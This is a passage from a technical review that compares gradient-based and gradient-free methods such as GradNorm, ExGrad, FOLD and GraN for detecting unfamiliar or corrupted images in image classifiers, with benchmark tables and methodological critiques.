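| Monte Carlo dropout | 73.3 | 86.9 | 88.7 |

The epistemic estimate beat all other methods on the two retinal collections, but the aleatoric estimate did better on CIFAR-10. A network trained on retinas was given no information about photographs of trucks, so by the usual definitions its epistemic uncertainty should be the one that rises. Xu and Fan explain that the aleatoric branch also responds to regions of feature space with little training data. If so, the two branches do not cleanly separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

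The better estimate also varied by dataset when Xu and Fan looked for wrong diagnoses. On the glaucoma data, the aleatoric estimate reached 87.0% and the epistemic one 76.9%. On HAM10000, a collection of skin lesions, the aleatoric estimate reached 76.9% and the epistemic one 85.5%. Xu and Fan attribute this to different sources of error in the two datasets. A user who doesn't know which source dominates would need labelled test data to choose between the estimates.

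Training the two branches together contributed more than the term that rewards large changes to the activations. The epistemic AUROC on PAPILA fell from 87.7% to 83.9% without that term, and to 77.1% without the aleatoric branch. The epistemic estimate also improved when the module was placed earlier in the network, whereas Wang and Ji obtained better results by giving later layers more weight. These findings need not conflict, because a module placed early still measures the effect of its change on all later layers. Xu and Fan did not include REGrad or ExGrad in these comparisons, so it remains open whether a trained module detects unfamiliar inputs better than a gradient score.

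## Whether gradients say more than output confidence

On ImageNet, GradNorm (the gradient norm with a uniform target label) detects unfamiliar images considerably better than output confidence. But at the last layer this norm is the product of two numbers available from a forward pass, so Igoe and colleagues argue that its success has little to do with gradients. Only the gradients of earlier layers could add new information, and there is less evidence on those.

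### The case for gradients

Huang and colleagues argue that GradNorm separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs better than features or outputs alone because it combines information from both. Output confidence leaves out the length of the feature vector h, and a score based on features alone leaves out how the network divides its probability among the classes. GradNorm works on an already trained network and needs no correct labels, examples of unfamiliar data or tuning.

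Lee and AlRegib argue that a gradient indicates where the network would have to change to fit an input, because it has an entry for every parameter. Large changes in earlier layers would suggest that the network lacks the right features.

Gradients from earlier layers matter most when a network maps an unfamiliar image to nearly the same feature vector h as a familiar one, because the outputs and last-layer gradients are then nearly the same too. An earlier layer's gradient depends on that layer's activations and on an error signal passed back from the output, and both can still differ between the two images. In principle, such gradients could detect an input that no score based on h and the probabilities can.

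### GradNorm on ImageNet

Huang and colleagues tested GradNorm on a ResNetv2-101 trained on ImageNet's 1,000 classes. For unfamiliar data, they used 10,000 images each from iNaturalist (plants and animals), SUN and Places (both scenes), plus 5,640 photographs of textures. For the first three collections, they picked classes that do not occur in ImageNet.

The best of the existing methods was the energy score, which is computed from the logits:

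$$E = \log \sum_k e^{z_k}$$

A high energy score indicates a familiar input. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the score is 2.41. Adding 3 to every logit raises it to 5.41 but leaves the probabilities unchanged. Unlike output confidence, the energy score therefore depends on the overall level of the logits.

The table gives averages over the four unfamiliar collections, in per cent. The Mahalanobis score measures how far an input's features are from those typical of each class.

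| Score | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 76.96 | 79.29 |
| Energy | 71.03 | 82.74 |
| Mahalanobis | 81.69 | 62.02 |
| Feature factor of GradNorm alone | 71.00 | 74.65 |
| Output factor of GradNorm alone | 73.18 | 81.66 |
| GradNorm | 54.70 | 86.31 |

GradNorm's FPR95 is 16 points lower than the energy score's, although it still mistakes more than half of the unfamiliar images for familiar ones. It also performs much better than each of its factors alone, which supports the argument about joint information.

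The advantage is smaller or absent in some other settings. With a DenseNet-121, GradNorm reduced the FPR95 from 51.29% to 41.00%, but its AUROC was only 0.8 points higher than the energy score's. On a small network trained on CIFAR-100, its average AUROC was higher than the energy score's (81.72% against 78.01%), but on scene photographs it reached 65.99%, lower than both the energy score (72.98%) and the highest probability (69.05%).

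GradNorm also did worse on larger networks. Among five ImageNet networks from the same family, its AUROC was 84.6% for the second smallest and 78.9% for the largest. Huang and colleagues suggest that too many parameters make the gradients of familiar and unfamiliar images more alike.

### Which layer, norm and temperature work best

If gradients reveal where a network would have to change, those from earlier layers should help detect unfamiliar images. In the ImageNet experiment they did not:

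| Parameters included in the norm | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Last layer only | 54.70 | 86.31 |
| Block 4 | 65.07 | 85.11 |
| Block 3 | 71.73 | 78.11 |
| Block 2 | 74.34 | 76.63 |
| Block 1 (closest to the input) | 73.52 | 76.41 |
| All parameters | 69.35 | 81.14 |

The last layer alone gave the best result, and including the other layers lowered the AUROC by 5 points. This is convenient because the last-layer norm needs no backward pass, but it weakens the case for calling GradNorm a gradient method.

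The choice of norm made an even larger difference. The average AUROC was 86.31% with the L1 norm, 79.00% with the L2 norm, and 74.27% with the L∞ norm, which keeps only the largest entry. Huang and colleagues explain that the L1 norm gives equal weight to all parts of the gradient, while higher norms emphasise the largest entries.

At the last layer, each of these norms is the norm of p − q times the norm of h, so changing the norm changes both factors. For the L∞ norm, the output factor ranks images in the same order as the highest probability, which alone gives an AUROC of 79.29%. Multiplying the output factor by the size of the largest feature lowers the AUROC by 5 points, so that size is a poor sign of whether an image is familiar.

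No norm was best for all unfamiliar data. An exponent of 0.8 gave an AUROC of 92.07% on textures, compared with 81.07% for the L1 norm, but it was nearly 8 points worse than the L1 norm on iNaturalist. A user who does not know what kind of unfamiliar image to expect has no basis for choosing between the two norms.

Dividing the logits by a temperature T before the softmax changes how much the output factor affects GradNorm's ranking. As T approaches zero, every prediction approaches complete certainty, so the output factor becomes constant and only the length of h affects the ranking. At T = 0.0625, GradNorm's AUROC was 74.74%, almost the same as the 74.65% for the feature factor alone. At the usual T = 1, it was 86.31%, the highest of the temperatures Huang and colleagues tried.

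### The same information without gradients

Igoe and colleagues accept that GradNorm combines features and outputs, but dispute that combining them requires gradients. They first tested gradient scores on MNIST digits, CIFAR-10 photographs and house numbers, using a publicly available network for each dataset and treating the other two datasets as unfamiliar. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for the last-layer versions of GradNorm and ExGrad (the average gradient norm over all labels, weighted by their probabilities) and for their output factors.

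| Training data | Unfamiliar data | GradNorm's output factor | GradNorm | ExGrad's output factor | ExGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 97.4 | 89.6 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| MNIST | House numbers | 99.0 | 97.1 | 98.8 | 97.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.8 | 91.3 | 92.5 | 92.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 94.8 | 99.5 | 94.4 | 91.9 |
| House numbers | MNIST | 81.1 | 73.5 | 81.3 | 84.0 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 95.5 | 92.6 | 95.6 | 93.1 |
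| Average | | 93.5 | 90.6 | 93.3 | 92.5 |

Each output factor beats its gradient score on five of the six pairs. Including the gradients of all layers raises ExGrad's average only to 92.6% and lowers GradNorm's to 89.2%. Using the highest probability as the score gives an average of 93.2%, and neither gradient score improved on that in this experiment.

On two of the pairs, multiplying by the length of the feature vector h helps one score and hurts the other. For the CIFAR-10 network and house numbers, it raises GradNorm's AUROC by 4.7 points and lowers ExGrad's by 2.5. For the house-number network and MNIST, it lowers GradNorm's by 7.6 points and raises ExGrad's by 2.7. A longer feature vector makes an input count as more familiar under GradNorm and less familiar under ExGrad, so the familiar images probably had longer feature vectors than the unfamiliar ones in the first case and shorter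 ones in the second.

On ImageNet, output scores alone were no longer enough. Igoe and colleagues used the same network and unfamiliar data as Huang and colleagues, and multiplied several output scores by $\|h\|_1$. One of these scores was the sum of variances, ExGrad's output factor, which they first subtracted from 1 so that a high value indicates a familiar image. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent.

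| Output score | Alone | Multiplied by $\|h\|_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 79.2 | 82.1 |
| Energy | 82.7 | 87.9 |
| Distance from the uniform distribution | 81.6 | 86.4 (GradNorm) |
| 1 minus the sum of variances | 79.9 | 74.8 |

The energy score multiplied by the feature norm beat GradNorm on all four unfamiliar collections. This score needs no gradient and does not follow from the norm of GradNorm's loss gradient. GradNorm's product of the feature norm and the output factor is therefore only one way to combine features and outputs, and the gradient derivation gives no reason to expect it to be the best.

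ExGrad reached only 69.4% on ImageNet, although its output factor alone reached 79.9%. Igoe and colleagues are unsure why, but suspect it is related to the large number of classes. A simpler explanation is that multiplying ExGrad's two factors cancels part of the signal, because the sum of variances is larger for unfamiliar images, while Huang and colleagues found that $\|h\|_1$ is larger for familiar ones.

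This does not explain the 74.8% in the last row, where both factors should be larger for familiar images. But on each of the four collections, this score is within half a percentage point of what Huang and colleagues measured for $\|h\|_1$ alone, so the output factor must have had almost no influence on the ranking. This would happen if the code averaged the variances over the 1,000 classes instead of adding them, because 1 minus the average is always between 0.999 and 1. If that is the cause, the low value does not measure how well the two factors work together.

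Igoe and colleagues also tried all 48 pairings of four output scores with twelve norms of h. The best, the energy score with an exponent of 0.3, reached 91.7%. They point out that they selected it on the test data, so the comparison is not entirely fair.

The gradient-free scores share GradNorm's weakness, since the best one depends on the network. On the small datasets, multiplying the energy score by $\|h\|_1$ lowered its average AUROC from 91.0% to 89.6%. Igoe and colleagues conclude that outputs are enough for easy classification tasks, but that harder ones also require the features.

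They are right about the last layer, because the norm can be computed exactly from h and the probabilities. The claim that joint information helps on ImageNet still holds. It is also compatible with Wang and Ji's results on CIFAR-100, where gradient scores succeeded although entropy failed, and the last layer alone accounted for most of the gain.

### Do gradients reveal missing features?

Igoe and colleagues also question Lee and AlRegib's idea that an unfamiliar input has a large gradient because the network lacks the features to represent it. A gradient for one input and one label describes how to improve the prediction for that input alone, which may not require new features. For example, if a network's logits are 2, 1 and 0, changing the last layer's offsets by −1, 0 and +1 makes all three equal and the prediction uniform. This leaves the features unchanged, although the network's predictions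 for other inputs may get worse.

To rule out such shortcuts, they designed a score called BatchGrad. It adds one training example from each class to the loss, so that a good solution has to fit the new input without spoiling the predictions for familiar ones. The score is

$$\sum_k p_k \left\| \nabla_\theta \Big( \log p_k(x) + \sum_{i=1}^{C} \log p_{y_i}(x_i) \Big) \right\|_1$$

where x is the new input and $x_i$ is a training example with the correct label $y_i$. If gradients reveal missing features, BatchGrad should work better with the gradients of all layers than with those of the last one. The result was the opposite, with an average AUROC of 78.7% for all layers and 92.5% for the last layer. Igoe and colleagues conclude that missing features do not explain why gradient scores work.

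The results for individual pairs make this conclusion less convincing:

| Training data | Unfamiliar data | BatchGrad, last layer | BatchGrad, all layers | ExGrad, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | MNIST | 85.1 | 84.3 | 83.0 |
| House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 92.2 | 94.7 | 94.7 |
| MNIST | House numbers | 97.5 | 97.4 | 97.7 |
| MNIST | CIFAR-10 | 96.3 | 95.0 | 96.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 92.0 | 50.5 | 92.1 |
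| CIFAR-10 | MNIST | 92.1 | 50.2 | 91.8 |

All of the difference comes from the CIFAR-10 network. On the other four pairs, the last-layer and all-layer scores both average 92.8%. On the CIFAR-10 network, the all-layer score is no better than chance, while the all-layer version of ExGrad works normally. This looks like a fault in the score on that network rather than evidence about the network's features. For instance, the gradients of the ten training examples may have been so large in the earlier layers that they outweighed the gradient of the new input.

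BatchGrad also has a more basic problem. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, and a trained network's gradients are close to zero on examples it fits well. Adding such examples therefore hardly changes the result, which makes BatchGrad almost the same as ExGrad. On the first four pairs in the table, the two all-layer scores differ by at most 1.5 points.

BatchGrad therefore does not measure how hard it would be to fit the new input and the training examples together. Measuring that would require several training steps on the combined examples, or at least a check of how much a step that lowers the loss on the new input raises the loss on the training examples. A single gradient at the trained parameters cannot reveal a conflict that appears only after the parameters change.

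The more informative evidence against missing features is that all-layer norms did no better than last-layer norms in the ordinary tests, on small datasets and on ImageNet. But an all-layer norm adds up the gradients of all layers into one number. Suppose the gradient norms in an early and a late layer are 4 and 1 for one image, and 1 and 4 for another. Both images have a total of 5, although the network would have to change in different places. A detector can tell these images apart only if it receives the two norms separately. Lee and AlRegib's detector does receive them separately, because it is a classifier trained on one norm per set of parameters.

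Huang and colleagues reran Lee and AlRegib's detector on ImageNet. Lee and AlRegib had trained it on the kinds of unfamiliar data it would be tested on, so for a fairer comparison, Huang and colleagues trained it to distinguish ImageNet images from uniform noise. Its average AUROC was 78.27%, compared with 86.31% for GradNorm, but it did better than GradNorm on textures (84.16% compared with 81.07%).

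The last-layer norm with an exponent of 0.8 reached 92.07% on the same texture images, so textures can be detected without the earlier layers, and the textures result does not show that those layers contain useful information. The poor average does not settle the question either, since a classifier that has learned to recognise noise may fail on photographs of plants for reasons unrelated to gradients.

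A direct test would train one classifier on the features and outputs and another on those plus the layer-by-layer gradients, then compare the two on kinds of data that neither saw in training. Riedlinger and colleagues came close to this. They found a small gain from adding gradients to other uncertainty methods for object detectors, but they tested for false boxes on ordinary images rather than for unfamiliar data.

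### Gradients of a logit with respect to features

Some newer detectors use derivatives with respect to the feature vector instead of the parameters. The method in *Gradient Short-Circuit* is based on the idea that an unfamiliar input may get a high logit because a few features happen to match the predicted class. It calculates the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to each feature, zeroes the 5% of features with the largest gradients, and computes the energy score from the resulting logits.

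Suppose the weights for the class dog are 3, 0.5 and 0.2. An input with features (2, 0, 0) and one with features (1, 4, 5) both get a logit of 6. The first feature has the largest gradient, and setting it to zero lowers the logit to 0 for the first input but only to 3 for the second. If unfamiliar inputs tend to depend on a single feature, as the first one does, this step helps the energy score separate them from familiar inputs.

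The gradient contributes very little when the method is applied to the features that enter a linear last layer. The gradient of a class's logit is then that class's weight vector $w_c$, which is the same for every input that the network assigns to class $c$. A table of the largest weights for each class would therefore select the same features without a backward pass.

This also conflicts with the observation that motivated the method. *Gradient Short-Circuit* reports that the gradients of unfamiliar inputs are larger and more scattered than those of familiar ones. At a linear last layer, the gradient depends only on the predicted class, so a familiar and an unfamiliar input with the same predicted class have exactly the same gradient.

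The reported results are strong but hard to trust. On CIFAR-10, the method has an FPR95 of 7.91%, compared with 13.92% for the best competing method. On ImageNet, however, six of the competing methods have the same results on two different networks, MobileNetV2 and ResNet-50, to two decimal places and including the standard deviations. On CIFAR-100, the main comparison gives an FPR95 of 23.15% for the default settings, but a later test of the same settings gives 25.75%.

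### Local flatness

*Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Park, Jung and colleagues, 2026) examines the curvature of the loss instead of its gradient. On a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, the sum of the curvatures over all parameters was about 26,800 for familiar images, 46,500 for unfamiliar images that are hard to detect, and 61,300 for easier ones.

This curvature is closely related to the gradient scores. Apart from a term that depends on the second derivatives of the logits, the sum of the curvatures for one input is

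$$\sum_k p_k \, \|\nabla_\theta \log p_k\|_2^2$$

The same expression follows from the delta method when all parameters are equally uncertain. The curvature results therefore support the theory that unfamiliar inputs have larger gradients of this kind. But this does not make the expression a better detector than output confidence. In Igoe and colleagues' tests on small datasets, it averaged 92.1% with all layers, compared with 93.3% for the sum of variances alone.

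Because the full curvature is expensive to compute, Park and colleagues designed a cheaper score called FOLD. It uses the second derivatives of the energy score with respect to the features. With a linear last layer, their sum has a simple form:

$$\sum_k p_k \, \|w_k - \bar w\|_2^2, \qquad \bar w = \sum_k p_k w_k$$

Here $w_k$ is the weight vector of class $k$, and $\bar w$ is the average of these vectors, weighted by the predicted probabilities. The score is therefore large when the network divides its probability among classes with very different weight vectors. Computing it requires only the probabilities and the weights, so a forward pass is enough.

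Unlike output confidence, FOLD takes the similarity of classes into account. If a network gives 50% each to two dog breeds with the weight vectors (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), the FOLD score is 0.10. If it gives 50% each to a dog and a truck with the weight vectors (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the score is 1.00. The sum of variances is 0.5 in both cases. Networks often confuse two breeds on familiar images, but confusing a dog with a truck is a stronger sign that something is wrong.

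If all weight vectors had the same length and were at right angles, FOLD would rank inputs exactly as ExGrad's output factor does. Park and colleagues measured how much the weights add by comparing FOLD with the curvature with respect to the logits, which equals the sum of variances. Including the weights made no difference on CIFAR-10 but raised the AUROC from 86.35% to 88.65% on ImageNet-200, a 200-class version of ImageNet.

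FOLD also divides the features h by $\|h\|^\alpha$, where α is between 0 and 1, before computing the probabilities. It does this because long feature vectors push the prediction towards certainty and make the curvature vanish. Park and colleagues applied the same rescaling to the highest probability. The table gives the AUROC in per cent.

| Rescaling | Highest probability, CIFAR-10 | FOLD, CIFAR-10 | Highest probability, ImageNet-200 | FOLD, ImageNet-200 |
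|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (α = 0) | 89.83 | 89.72 | 87.41 | 87.81 |
| Partial | 91.92 | 92.42 | 88.31 | 88.65 |
| Full (α = 1) | 92.01 | 92.46 | 87.65 | 62.23 |

Most of the improvement comes from the rescaling. With the best rescaling for each score, FOLD is only 0.3 to 0.5 points ahead of the highest probability. Removing the length of h completely helps on CIFAR-10 but ruins FOLD on ImageNet-200, which fits Igoe and colleagues' finding that features matter more in harder tasks.

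Park and colleagues prove for a simplified two-class model that the curvature is larger on average for unfamiliar data. The proof assumes that unfamiliar inputs lie, on average, no farther from the decision boundary than familiar ones. This nearly assumes the conclusion, since the curvature in this model is largest near the boundary, where the network is least confident. The assumption also excludes the inputs that matter most for a comparison with output confidence, those the network misclassifies with high confidence.

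### Comparison on a shared benchmark

Results from different papers are hard to compare because the networks and test data differ. OpenOOD is a shared benchmark that holds both constant. Its unfamiliar data include some that resemble the training data and some that do not. Park and colleagues ran FOLD on OpenOOD and took the results for the other methods from version 1.5 of the benchmark. In the table, KNN measures the distance to the nearest training examples in feature space, and ReAct limits unusually large features before computing the energy score. The numbers are AUROCs in per cent, averaged over all unfamiliar datasets.

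| Method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-200 | ImageNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest probability | 89.83 | 78.60 | 87.41 | 81.55 | 84.35 |
| Energy | 90.00 | 80.15 | 87.51 | 84.03 | 85.42 |
| KNN | 92.19 | 81.66 | 88.52 | 82.55 | 86.23 |
| ReAct | 89.31 | 80.52 | 88.13 | 87.15 | 86.28 |
| FOLD | 92.46 | 81.94 | 88.65 | 85.74 | 87.20 |
| FOLD, automatic α | 92.46 | 79.76 | 88.37 | 84.38 | 86.24 |

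The highest probability is a stronger baseline here than in many papers that propose a new detector. FOLD's average is less than 3 points higher, and part of this lead depends on choosing a suitable α for each dataset. Park and colleagues also developed a way to choose α automatically, without unfamiliar data. It removes the correct class's logit from the network's outputs for familiar images, which simulates an unknown class, and picks the α that best separates the altered outputs from the originals. FOLD's average then equals those of KNN and ReAct, neither of which uses gradients or curvature.

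GradNorm is not part of this comparison. Its ImageNet result is well supported for one network, since Igoe and colleagues obtained nearly the same AUROC with Huang and colleagues' code. They did not repeat the experiment on another ImageNet network, and GradNorm did worse than chance on the DenseNet that Lee and colleagues trained on house numbers.

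## Detecting corrupted inputs

The unfamiliar images in the tests so far mostly came from other datasets or showed unknown classes. A corrupted image still has a correct label, which the network may predict despite the corruption. A detector can therefore aim to flag every corrupted image, or only those where the corruption causes a wrong prediction. Lee and AlRegib tried to flag every corrupted image and came close to a perfect score on one of two datasets. Two later methods, GraN and GIT, aim to flag only those that cause wrong predictions.

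### Lee and AlRegib's experiment

Lee and AlRegib used two collections of degraded images. CIFAR-10-C contains the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images with 19 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity. The corruptions cover noise, blur, weather and digital effects such as compression, and every image keeps its original label (*Random Feature Gaussian Process Attention*, 2026). CURE-TSR contains traffic signs under real and simulated conditions such as haze, snow and a dirty lens, also at five levels.

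For each dataset, Lee and AlRegib trained a ResNet-18 on clean images only. They then computed gradients for clean and corrupted test images, using a target label that marked every class as correct. For each image, they recorded the squared norm of the gradient for each set of weights or biases, which gave a list of a few dozen numbers. They trained a two-layer network on 40% of these lists to separate clean from corrupted images, and used another 40% for validation and 20% for testing.

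The same procedure had worked well on most out-of-distribution data. When the CIFAR-10 network was given images of house numbers, the procedure detected them with an AUROC of 99.84%, compared with 97.10% for the Mahalanobis method and 88.30% for the highest predicted probability. The Mahalanobis method was better on small photographs from ImageNet, with an AUROC of 99.68% compared with 93.18% for this procedure.

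For corrupted images, Lee and AlRegib compared their detector only with the Mahalanobis method. They reported results for eight kinds of corruption that are the same or similar in both collections. The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, for some of them.

| Corruption | Severity | CIFAR-10-C, Mahalanobis | CIFAR-10-C, gradients | CURE-TSR, Mahalanobis | CURE-TSR, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
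| Noise | 1 | 96.63 | 99.95 | 25.46 | 50.20 |
| Noise | 5 | 99.71 | 99.99 | 83.14 | 94.81 |
| Dirty lens | 1 | 93.37 | 99.94 | 29.78 | 51.21 |
| Dirty lens | 3 | 95.66 | 99.96 | 46.60 | 82.10 |
| Exposure | 1 | 91.39 | 99.87 | 74.90 | 88.13 |
| Exposure | 2 | 91.00 | 99.85 | 99.96 | 96.78 |
| Snow | 1 | 93.64 | 99.94 | 28.11 | 61.34 |
| Snow | 4 | 94.22 | 99.95 | 99.34 | 96.13 |
| Haze | 1 | 95.52 | 99.95 | 66.51 | 95.83 |
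| Haze | 3 | 99.28 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 99.95 |

On CIFAR-10-C, the gradient detector scored highest in all 40 comparisons and never fell below 99.75%. On CURE-TSR, it scored highest in 30 of 40. The Mahalanobis method scored highest in the other ten, by at most 3.2 points, and the gradient detector also scored above 96% in each of those.

According to the abstract, the gradient method improves detection of corrupted inputs by up to 35.7%. No pair of results gives exactly this number. The closest is a difference of 35.50 percentage points, for traffic signs seen through a dirty lens at severity 3, where the gradient detector reached 82.10% and the Mahalanobis method 46.60%. The 35.7% figure therefore comes from a case where the baseline did worse than chance.

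### A baseline below chance

The Mahalanobis method's AUROC fell below 50% in nine of the 40 CURE-TSR comparisons. On mild noise, reversing the method's score would raise its AUROC from 25.46% to 74.54%, far above the gradient detector's 50.20%. Reversing the score would also put the Mahalanobis method ahead on mild snow and on a dirty lens at the two lowest severities, with 70% to 72% against 51% to 61% for the gradient detector.

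The gradient detector learned from labelled examples which values indicate corruption. The full Mahalanobis method also fits weights to labelled examples, so results this far below chance suggest that Lee and AlRegib used a version with a fixed direction, or that the setup was faulty. Either way, the large gaps at low severity are weak evidence that gradients contain more information than features.

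The follow-up study by Lee and colleagues supports this suspicion. They report accuracy, the share of images that the detector sorts correctly, because the AUROC was so often close to 100%. On traffic signs with mild noise, the Mahalanobis method reached 53.67% and the gradient detector 50.22%. The Mahalanobis method was also ahead at the lowest severity for a dirty lens, shadows and loss of colour. In the first study, by contrast, the gradient detector was ahead at the lowest severity for noise, a dirty lens and loss of colour.

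At higher severities, gradients remained clearly more accurate on several corruptions. For codec errors, which are faults in compressed video, their average accuracy was 78.66%, against 56.49% for the Mahalanobis method. Lee and colleagues tested whether the differences were statistically significant for all 60 combinations of corruption and severity in CURE-TSR. Gradients were significantly better in 30, the Mahalanobis method was significantly better in 7, and there was no significant difference in 23. On CIFAR-10-C, gradients did better in all 95 comparisons.

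These tests repeated five-fold cross-validation twice, so they account for how the data were divided. They do not measure how much the results would change with a newly trained classifier, because Lee and colleagues used only one per dataset.

### What near-perfect detection means

If a detector responds to damage in an image, its accuracy should rise with the severity of the damage. In the follow-up study, the gradient detector's accuracy on CIFAR-10-C rose from 99.01% at severity 1 to 99.95% at severity 5 for Gaussian blur, but barely changed for brightness, going from 98.48% to 98.57%. The Mahalanobis method's accuracy for brightness also barely changed, going from 84.10% to 83.83%, although it was far enough below 100% to rise substantially.

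Both methods may therefore respond to something other than the change in brightness, possibly a difference in how the clean and corrupted images were stored or prepared, which would be the same at every severity. Running clean images through the corruption software with the corruption switched off would test this. If the detector still separated them from the originals, the near-perfect scores would be weak evidence that it detects fog or noise.

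The scores also depend on labelled examples. An AUROC of 99.95% on mild noise shows that a detector can separate clean and noisy images by their gradients after being trained on thousands of each, but not that it would detect a corruption nobody had anticipated.

Lee and colleagues did test unforeseen changes, but with adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause an error. For a ResNet, they trained the detector on one type of attack and tested it on six others. Its AUROC was between 90% and 98% on five but only 60.50% on the sixth, called the semantic attack. A detector trained on the semantic attack reached 90.15%. Unforeseen corruptions could cause a similar drop.

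Anyone with labelled examples of a corruption could also train a detector directly on the images. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) takes this approach for cameras in driver-assistance systems. Its monitor learns from twelve kinds of synthetic degradation and predicts the type and severity of the damage from a single image. It also predicts an overall health score, which one severe fault, such as a blocked lens, can dominate. The monitor does not need gradients or feedback from the network that interprets the scene.

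A fair test of gradients would train the same small detector on different inputs, such as gradient norms, activation norms and simple pixel statistics. In *Gradient-Based Adversarial and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Lee, Prabhushankar and AlRegib (2022) plotted the size of the gradients and activations in several layers of a ResNet-18. Gradients separated adversarial images from ordinary ones more clearly than activations did. But they did not train a detector on the activation norms or include corrupted images in the comparison.

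Pixel statistics matter because noise or a change in brightness can directly alter the first layer's gradient. This may also have happened in the MNIST comparison.

Lee and AlRegib also do not mention keeping each corrupted image with its clean counterpart when they divided the data. With a random split, the counterpart of a test image would be in the training set 40% of the time. This probably did not inflate the results, because the counterpart has the opposite label. A detector that had memorised a photograph of a truck as "clean" would wrongly accept the same truck in fog.

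The overlap would be more serious if one detector were trained on several severities at once, because its data could then include the same truck in light and heavy fog, both labelled "corrupted". Lee and AlRegib appear to have trained a separate detector for each comparison. Using different photographs for each role avoids the problem. *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales* (2026) does this on CIFAR-10-C, with up to 50 clean images for calibration and 5,000 others for the corrupted stream. Its method monitors the entropy of a ResNet-20's output, so it requires no gradients.

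### Which uncertainty a corrupted input carries

Lee and AlRegib present gradients as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, but they classify corruption as a source of aleatoric uncertainty. If corruption caused only aleatoric uncertainty, a good measure of epistemic uncertainty should not react to it, so the near-perfect scores on CIFAR-10-C would count against gradients as such a measure.

*TCUQ* (2025), a paper on uncertainty estimates for very small devices, describes noise as mainly aleatoric, blur as more epistemic, and fog and snow as a mixture. But the type of corruption alone does not determine the kind of uncertainty, because epistemic uncertainty also depends on the network's training data.

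Suppose a network trained on clear photographs recognises 60% of traffic signs in fog. Adding foggy photographs to its training data raises this to 85%, and adding more brings no further improvement. The network made the errors that training fixed because it lacked knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), and it makes the remaining 15% because the fog hides details (aleatoric uncertainty). After this training, its uncertainty about foggy signs is almost entirely aleatoric. Lee and AlRegib trained their classifiers only on clean images, so at least part of the classifiers' uncertainty about corrupted images was probably epistemic.

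In *An out-of-distribution discriminator based on Bayesian neural network epistemic uncertainty* (2022), Ancell, Bennett and colleagues measured epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty separately. They generated small grey images of a noisy background, some with a bright spot and some without, and trained a network to estimate the strength of the spot. For each image, they drew 100 parameter settings from an approximate posterior and used the spread of the predictions as the epistemic uncertainty. A second output of the network estimated the aleatoric uncertainty.

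In one experiment, they trained the network on 10,000 images and then added salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white and was absent from the training images. Epistemic uncertainty increased with the number of affected pixels. In another experiment, they varied the strength of the ordinary background noise and included all its levels in training. Stronger noise raised the aleatoric uncertainty, except that it was unexpectedly high at the lowest noise level. The epistemic uncertainty stayed roughly constant.

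Noise can therefore increase either kind of uncertainty, depending on whether the network has learned from similar noise. The evidence comes from one artificial regression task and an approximate posterior that treats all parameters as independent. Ancell and colleagues did not include gradient scores, but their two experiments would be a useful test of them. A score that tracks epistemic uncertainty should rise with unfamiliar salt-and-pepper noise and stay flat as familiar background noise gets stronger. In a classifier, ExGrad would probably rise in both cases, because at the last layer it contains the aleatoric term.

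Ancell and colleagues also measured what share of corrupted images they could detect with a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of normal ones. With 40% of the pixels corrupted, this share grew as the training set grew from 100 to 60,000 images. Li and colleagues had found that detection got worse with more training data, but they used a Bayesian last layer and images of unknown classes. The networks and tasks differ too much to identify why the findings disagree, but Ancell and colleagues' result shows that more training data does not always make epistemic uncertainty a worse detector.

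### Detecting errors instead of corruption

A detector that identifies every corrupted image can still be poor at identifying which predictions to reject. Suppose a network correctly classifies 900 of 1,000 slightly foggy photographs. A perfect corruption detector would reject all 1,000, including the 900 classified correctly. If it gives them all the same score, its AUROC for separating errors from correct answers is 50%.

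Lust and Condurache (2021), in *Efficient detection of adversarial, out-of-distribution and other misclassified samples*, therefore included corrupted images that the network still classifies correctly and counted them as normal. Their method, GraN, first blurs the input x slightly to remove noise, which gives a smoothed image x̃. It takes the predicted class y from the original image and uses it as the target label for the smoothed one. For every layer l, it then computes

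$$v_l = \left\| \nabla_{\theta_l} L(\tilde x, y) \right\|_1$$

A logistic regression takes a weighted sum of these numbers and turns it into an estimated probability that the prediction is wrong. Lust and Condurache trained it on predictions labelled as correct or incorrect.

When the gradient is computed on a smoothed copy of the image, a large gradient indicates that the prediction depended on fine detail that smoothing removed along with the noise. Suppose noise causes a network to call a dog a cat with a probability of 0.8. For the noisy image, the output factor at the last layer would be 2(1 − 0.8) = 0.4. If smoothing lowers the probability of cat to 0.1, the factor rises to 2(1 − 0.1) = 1.8.

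Lust and Condurache tested GraN on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers, using a DenseNet and a ResNet for each. They added Gaussian, shot or impulse noise, which imitate low light, the random arrival of photons and bit errors, respectively. They set each noise level so that the network misclassified half of the images. The detector then had to separate the wrong predictions from the right ones.

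They compared GraN with the Mahalanobis method and with a baseline that smooths the image but uses only the resulting change in the predicted class's probability. The table gives the AUROC in per cent for Gaussian noise.

| Network and data | Smoothing baseline | Mahalanobis | GraN |
|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | 82.23 | 57.89 | 92.63 |
| DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | 74.21 | 59.33 | 89.51 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 75.65 | 72.17 | 87.66 |
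| ResNet, CIFAR-100 | 73.32 | 82.31 | 87.96 |

GraN averaged 89.20% across all three kinds of noise and the errors on clean images, compared with 76.14% for the smoothing baseline and 73.44% for the Mahalanobis method. Lust and Condurache attribute the Mahalanobis method's weakness to the many images that lie close to the boundary between two classes. Right and wrong predictions there are about equally far from the training data, so distance alone cannot indicate which side of the boundary an image is on.

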